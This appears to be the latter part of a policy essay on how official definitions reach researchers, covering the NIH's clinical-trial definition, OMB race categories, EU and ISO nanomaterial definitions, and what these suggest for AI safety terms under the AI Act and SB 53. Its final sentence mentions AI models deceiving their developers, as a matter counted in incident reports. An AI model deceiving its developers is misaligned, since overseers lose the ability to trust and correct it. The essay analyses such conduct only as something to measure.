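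Two months after the reversal, the NIH changed another part of the definition, replacing its meaning of "intervention" with the one in the Common Rule, the shared federal regulations on research with human participants (NIH, 2026). The Common Rule's version covers manipulations "performed for research purposes", with no condition about modifying health, and includes procedures such as taking blood. SRAI's *NIH Clinical Trial Reforms and the Evolving Research Transparency Landscape* (2026), an article in a magazine for research administrators, concludes that more research now counts as a trial. The NIH says it had already been applying the two definitions in a similar way. If so, the change may make little difference, especially since a study must still pass the narrower test for outcomes.

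### What researchers did

The NIH never officially enforced the registration rules for basic research, but researchers changed how they applied for funding. Alison Preston, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Transmitter that programme officers disagreed about which experiments counted. NIH staff had pulled some of her colleagues' applications from review, so she switched all of hers to clinical trial applications. Reviewers could receive two similar proposals, only one of which included the trial documents. Those documents expanded some six-page research plans to 35 pages.

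This is good evidence that a funder can get scientists to use a category, but it doesn't show much about whether they come to think the category fits their work. Preston relabelled her applications to protect them. Another psychologist, Jan Wessel of the University of Iowa, welcomed the reversal as "classifying basic science as basic science", which suggests that more than a decade of the official definition had not changed how he saw his own work.

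Sometimes the new definition did affect a published paper. Surkar, Bland and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of remote limb ischemic conditioning on muscle strength*, tested whether briefly cutting off blood flow in one arm helps healthy young adults to strengthen the other. They explain that they first regarded the study as an experiment, but registered it as a clinical trial after enrolling a few participants because the NIH had changed its definition. Their title calls it a randomised controlled trial. But many researchers would have called it a trial anyway, because it assigned people at random to a real or sham procedure and measured a physical benefit, so the NIH's definition is a better explanation for the registration than for the title.

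The NIH's wording also appears outside American grants. *Historical Perspectives on Ethical and Regulatory Aspects of Human Participants Research*, a paper on cancer trials in Africa, quotes it to explain what a clinical trial is. Cancer treatment trials are clinical trials on anyone's definition, so the quotation doesn't show that the paper would also call a study of speech perception a clinical trial.

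Even researchers whose studies were clearly trials did not always do what the definition required. *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols* reports that from 2019 to 2022, researchers registered as many as 16–18% of NIH-funded trials late and posted results on time for only about half.

### The journals' definition

Medical researchers also had a definition of a clinical trial that did not depend on the NIH. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) adopted the World Health Organization's definition in June 2007, according to its *Clinical Trials Registration*. That definition covers any study that assigns people in advance to a health-related intervention to evaluate the effects on health outcomes. The NIH wrote a similar definition seven years later.

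Journal editors can enforce this definition on researchers without government funding. ICMJE's *L. Clinical Trials* recommends that all medical journals consider a trial only if its researchers registered it by the time the first participant gave consent. Exceptions should be rare, and authors have to explain why they registered late.

*Combining alcohol interventions with tobacco addictions treatment in primary care* shows researchers reclassifying a study as they prepared to publish. The investigators first thought their study fell outside the WHO's definition because its main outcome was whether health workers changed their behaviour. When they submitted the manuscript, they learned that registration was appropriate and registered the study late, citing a secondary outcome that concerned patients. The change came at the stage when a journal's rules matter most, though this does not prove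 that a journal forced it.

The journals' rules also limit the effect of the NIH's reversal. As SRAI points out, many basic experiments still meet the ICMJE definition. A psychologist may therefore have to show an editor that a study was registered as a clinical trial even though the NIH does not classify it as one.

### Race and ethnicity in medical data

*Office of Management and Budget Statistical Directive 15* (1977), issued by the office that oversees US federal statistics, set out the government's categories of race and ethnicity. Their purpose was to let federal agencies exchange data and report on civil rights in the same terms. The directive says that nobody should interpret the categories as "scientific or anthropological in nature".

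The 1977 directive listed four races: American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White. It treated Hispanic origin as a separate ethnicity. "White" meant a person with origins in any of the original peoples of Europe, North Africa or the Middle East. An agency could collect more detail only if it could combine the extra groups into the standard ones.

The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) describes how OMB revised the categories in 1997 and 2024. The 1997 revision separated Pacific Islanders from Asians and emphasised that people should normally choose their own categories. The 2024 revision combined race and ethnicity in one question and added a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin, making seven in all. OMB's *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) calls the categories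 "socio-political constructs" and says they are not an attempt to define race biologically or genetically.

The directive is addressed to agencies, but it reaches scientists through research funding. The NIH has a policy on including women and minorities in clinical research. The *Washington Update* from FASEB, a federation of biological societies, reports that the NIH revised this policy to reflect OMB's standard and applied it to all grants from 15 August 2025. Researchers who have to report participants in the official categories will usually ask about those categories, so their data are already sorted that way when they write a paper.

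This can affect scientific results even if everyone accepts the disclaimer. Suppose a study from the 1980s included 100 people of Indian origin, of whom 10 had diabetes, and 20 Samoans, of whom 5 did. Under the 1977 categories, the researchers could report a rate of 12.5% for "Asian or Pacific Islander" participants. Under the 1997 categories, they would report 10% for the Indian participants' group and 25% for the Samoans' group. A reader of the first result could easily miss the higher rate among Samoans, and a reader comparing the two reports might think that people's health had changed.

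Researchers can use OMB's racial categories without accepting any theory of race. Someone who regards race as purely social can still publish average blood pressures for "White" participants, a group OMB defined. The categories therefore enter the scientific literature more easily than the NIH's definition of a clinical trial did. Psychologists could object that their experiments were not trials, but scientists who dislike OMB's categories still need some way to compare new studies with decades of older ones.

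The new categories may not last. Ogletree, a law firm, reports that OMB moved the deadline for agencies to adopt them from March to September 2029. OMB (2026) gave agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans. An official told NPR (2025) that the Trump administration was considering whether to keep the changes. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* reports that the Census Bureau has dropped its plan for the new questions. Until agencies settle on one version, a Lebanese American could be counted as White in one federal data set and Middle Eastern in another.

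### Two definitions of "nanomaterial"

In 2011 the European Commission recommended a definition of "nanomaterial" for use in EU law and policy. A material qualified if at least half of its particles, by number, had one or more external dimensions between 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The 2022 revision kept the 50% test but limited it to solid particles, and clarified how to treat very thin fibres and plates.

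A recommendation is not legally binding by itself. The definition gained legal force when EU legislators used it in laws on particular products, such as biocides, and in the rules for registering chemicals. A manufacturer then had to find out whether its powder met the definition.

ISO had published its own definition in 2010. It covers any material with an external dimension, internal structure or surface structure on the nanoscale, and it sets no percentage. The two definitions serve different purposes and classify some materials differently.

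| Material | European Commission, 2022 | ISO |
|---|---|---|
| Powder with 60% of its particles, by number, at 50 nanometres | Yes | Yes |
| Powder with 40% of its particles at that size and the rest much larger | No | No fixed proportion, so a matter of judgement |
| Solid block full of pores 10 nanometres wide | No | Yes |
| Oil droplets 50 nanometres wide, suspended in water | No, the droplets are not solid | Yes |

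The EU defines nanomaterials by counting particles rather than weighing them, which can give surprising results. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 particles in a powder are spheres 50 nanometres across, and the other 400 are spheres of the same substance 500 nanometres across. The powder is a nanomaterial in the EU, although the small spheres make up only about 0.15% of its mass. A regulator may have good reasons to count this way, since very small particles can behave differently in the body, but an engineer buying the powder by the kilogram would probably consider it coarse.

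The Commission's definition was hard to test materials against, because particles often stick together and ordinary instruments can't easily count the small ones. The EU paid for research on this problem, including a project called NanoDefine, which developed methods for deciding whether a material meets the definition. Scientists doing that research had to use the legal sense, but a chemist who studies porous solids doesn't have to, and can cite ISO for calling them nanomaterials. Because ISO's definition exists, researchers can keep the broader sense without any disadvantage unless they are also registering a product, though this doesn't show which sense most of them prefer.

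### Which of these mechanisms apply to AI safety?

The three cases involve four ways an official definition can reach researchers, and AI safety currently has only weak versions of most.

| Mechanism | Effect in the older cases | AI safety terms in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of funding | NIH applicants relabelled their experiments, often unwillingly | Weak: the EU has commissioned some research in the AI Act's terms |
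| Mandatory data categories | OMB's categories became the usual way to sort American medical data | Beginning: companies notify models and report incidents by legal definitions |
| Publication rules | Journal editors made registration a condition of publication | No close equivalent at the main machine-learning conferences |
| A rival scientific definition | ISO's definition covers materials that the EU's leaves out, and the journals' still covers experiments the NIH has dropped | Present for "systemic risk" and "loss of control", largely absent for "general-purpose AI" |

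A public funder would find it hard to repeat what the NIH did, because the companies that build the most capable models conduct and fund much of the research on them. The experts who wrote reports for the Joint Research Centre used the Act's vocabulary because the work required it, but nobody required them to use it in their next grant application.

The comparison also fails because the NIH's rules put duties on scientists, while the AI Act and SB 53 put duties on companies. Thousands of scientists therefore had a reason to read the NIH's definition and fight it. A university researcher who disagrees with the Code of Practice about loss of control can ignore it without penalty, and so has little reason to adopt its wording or organise a protest. Researchers at a regulated company are closer to the NIH's applicants, but even they encounter the legal terms mostly in documents that go to regulators.

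"Clinical trial" was also a settled term when the NIH redefined it. Medical editors had agreed on a definition and could tell researchers which studies had to be registered. AI safety has no body with similar authority over publication, and several of its terms had competing senses before legislators used them. Researchers can therefore accept an official definition more easily where they had nothing better, as with "general-purpose AI", but no single group can adopt one for the field.

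Legal senses seem most likely to spread through data categories, which can influence research even if no researcher is persuaded to adopt the legal definitions. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, and researchers may use that list as a convenient sample of advanced models. Incident records would have a larger effect. Someone who used California's reports to estimate how often models deceive their developers would count only cases that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and miss the less dangerous ones that alignment researchers also want to study.
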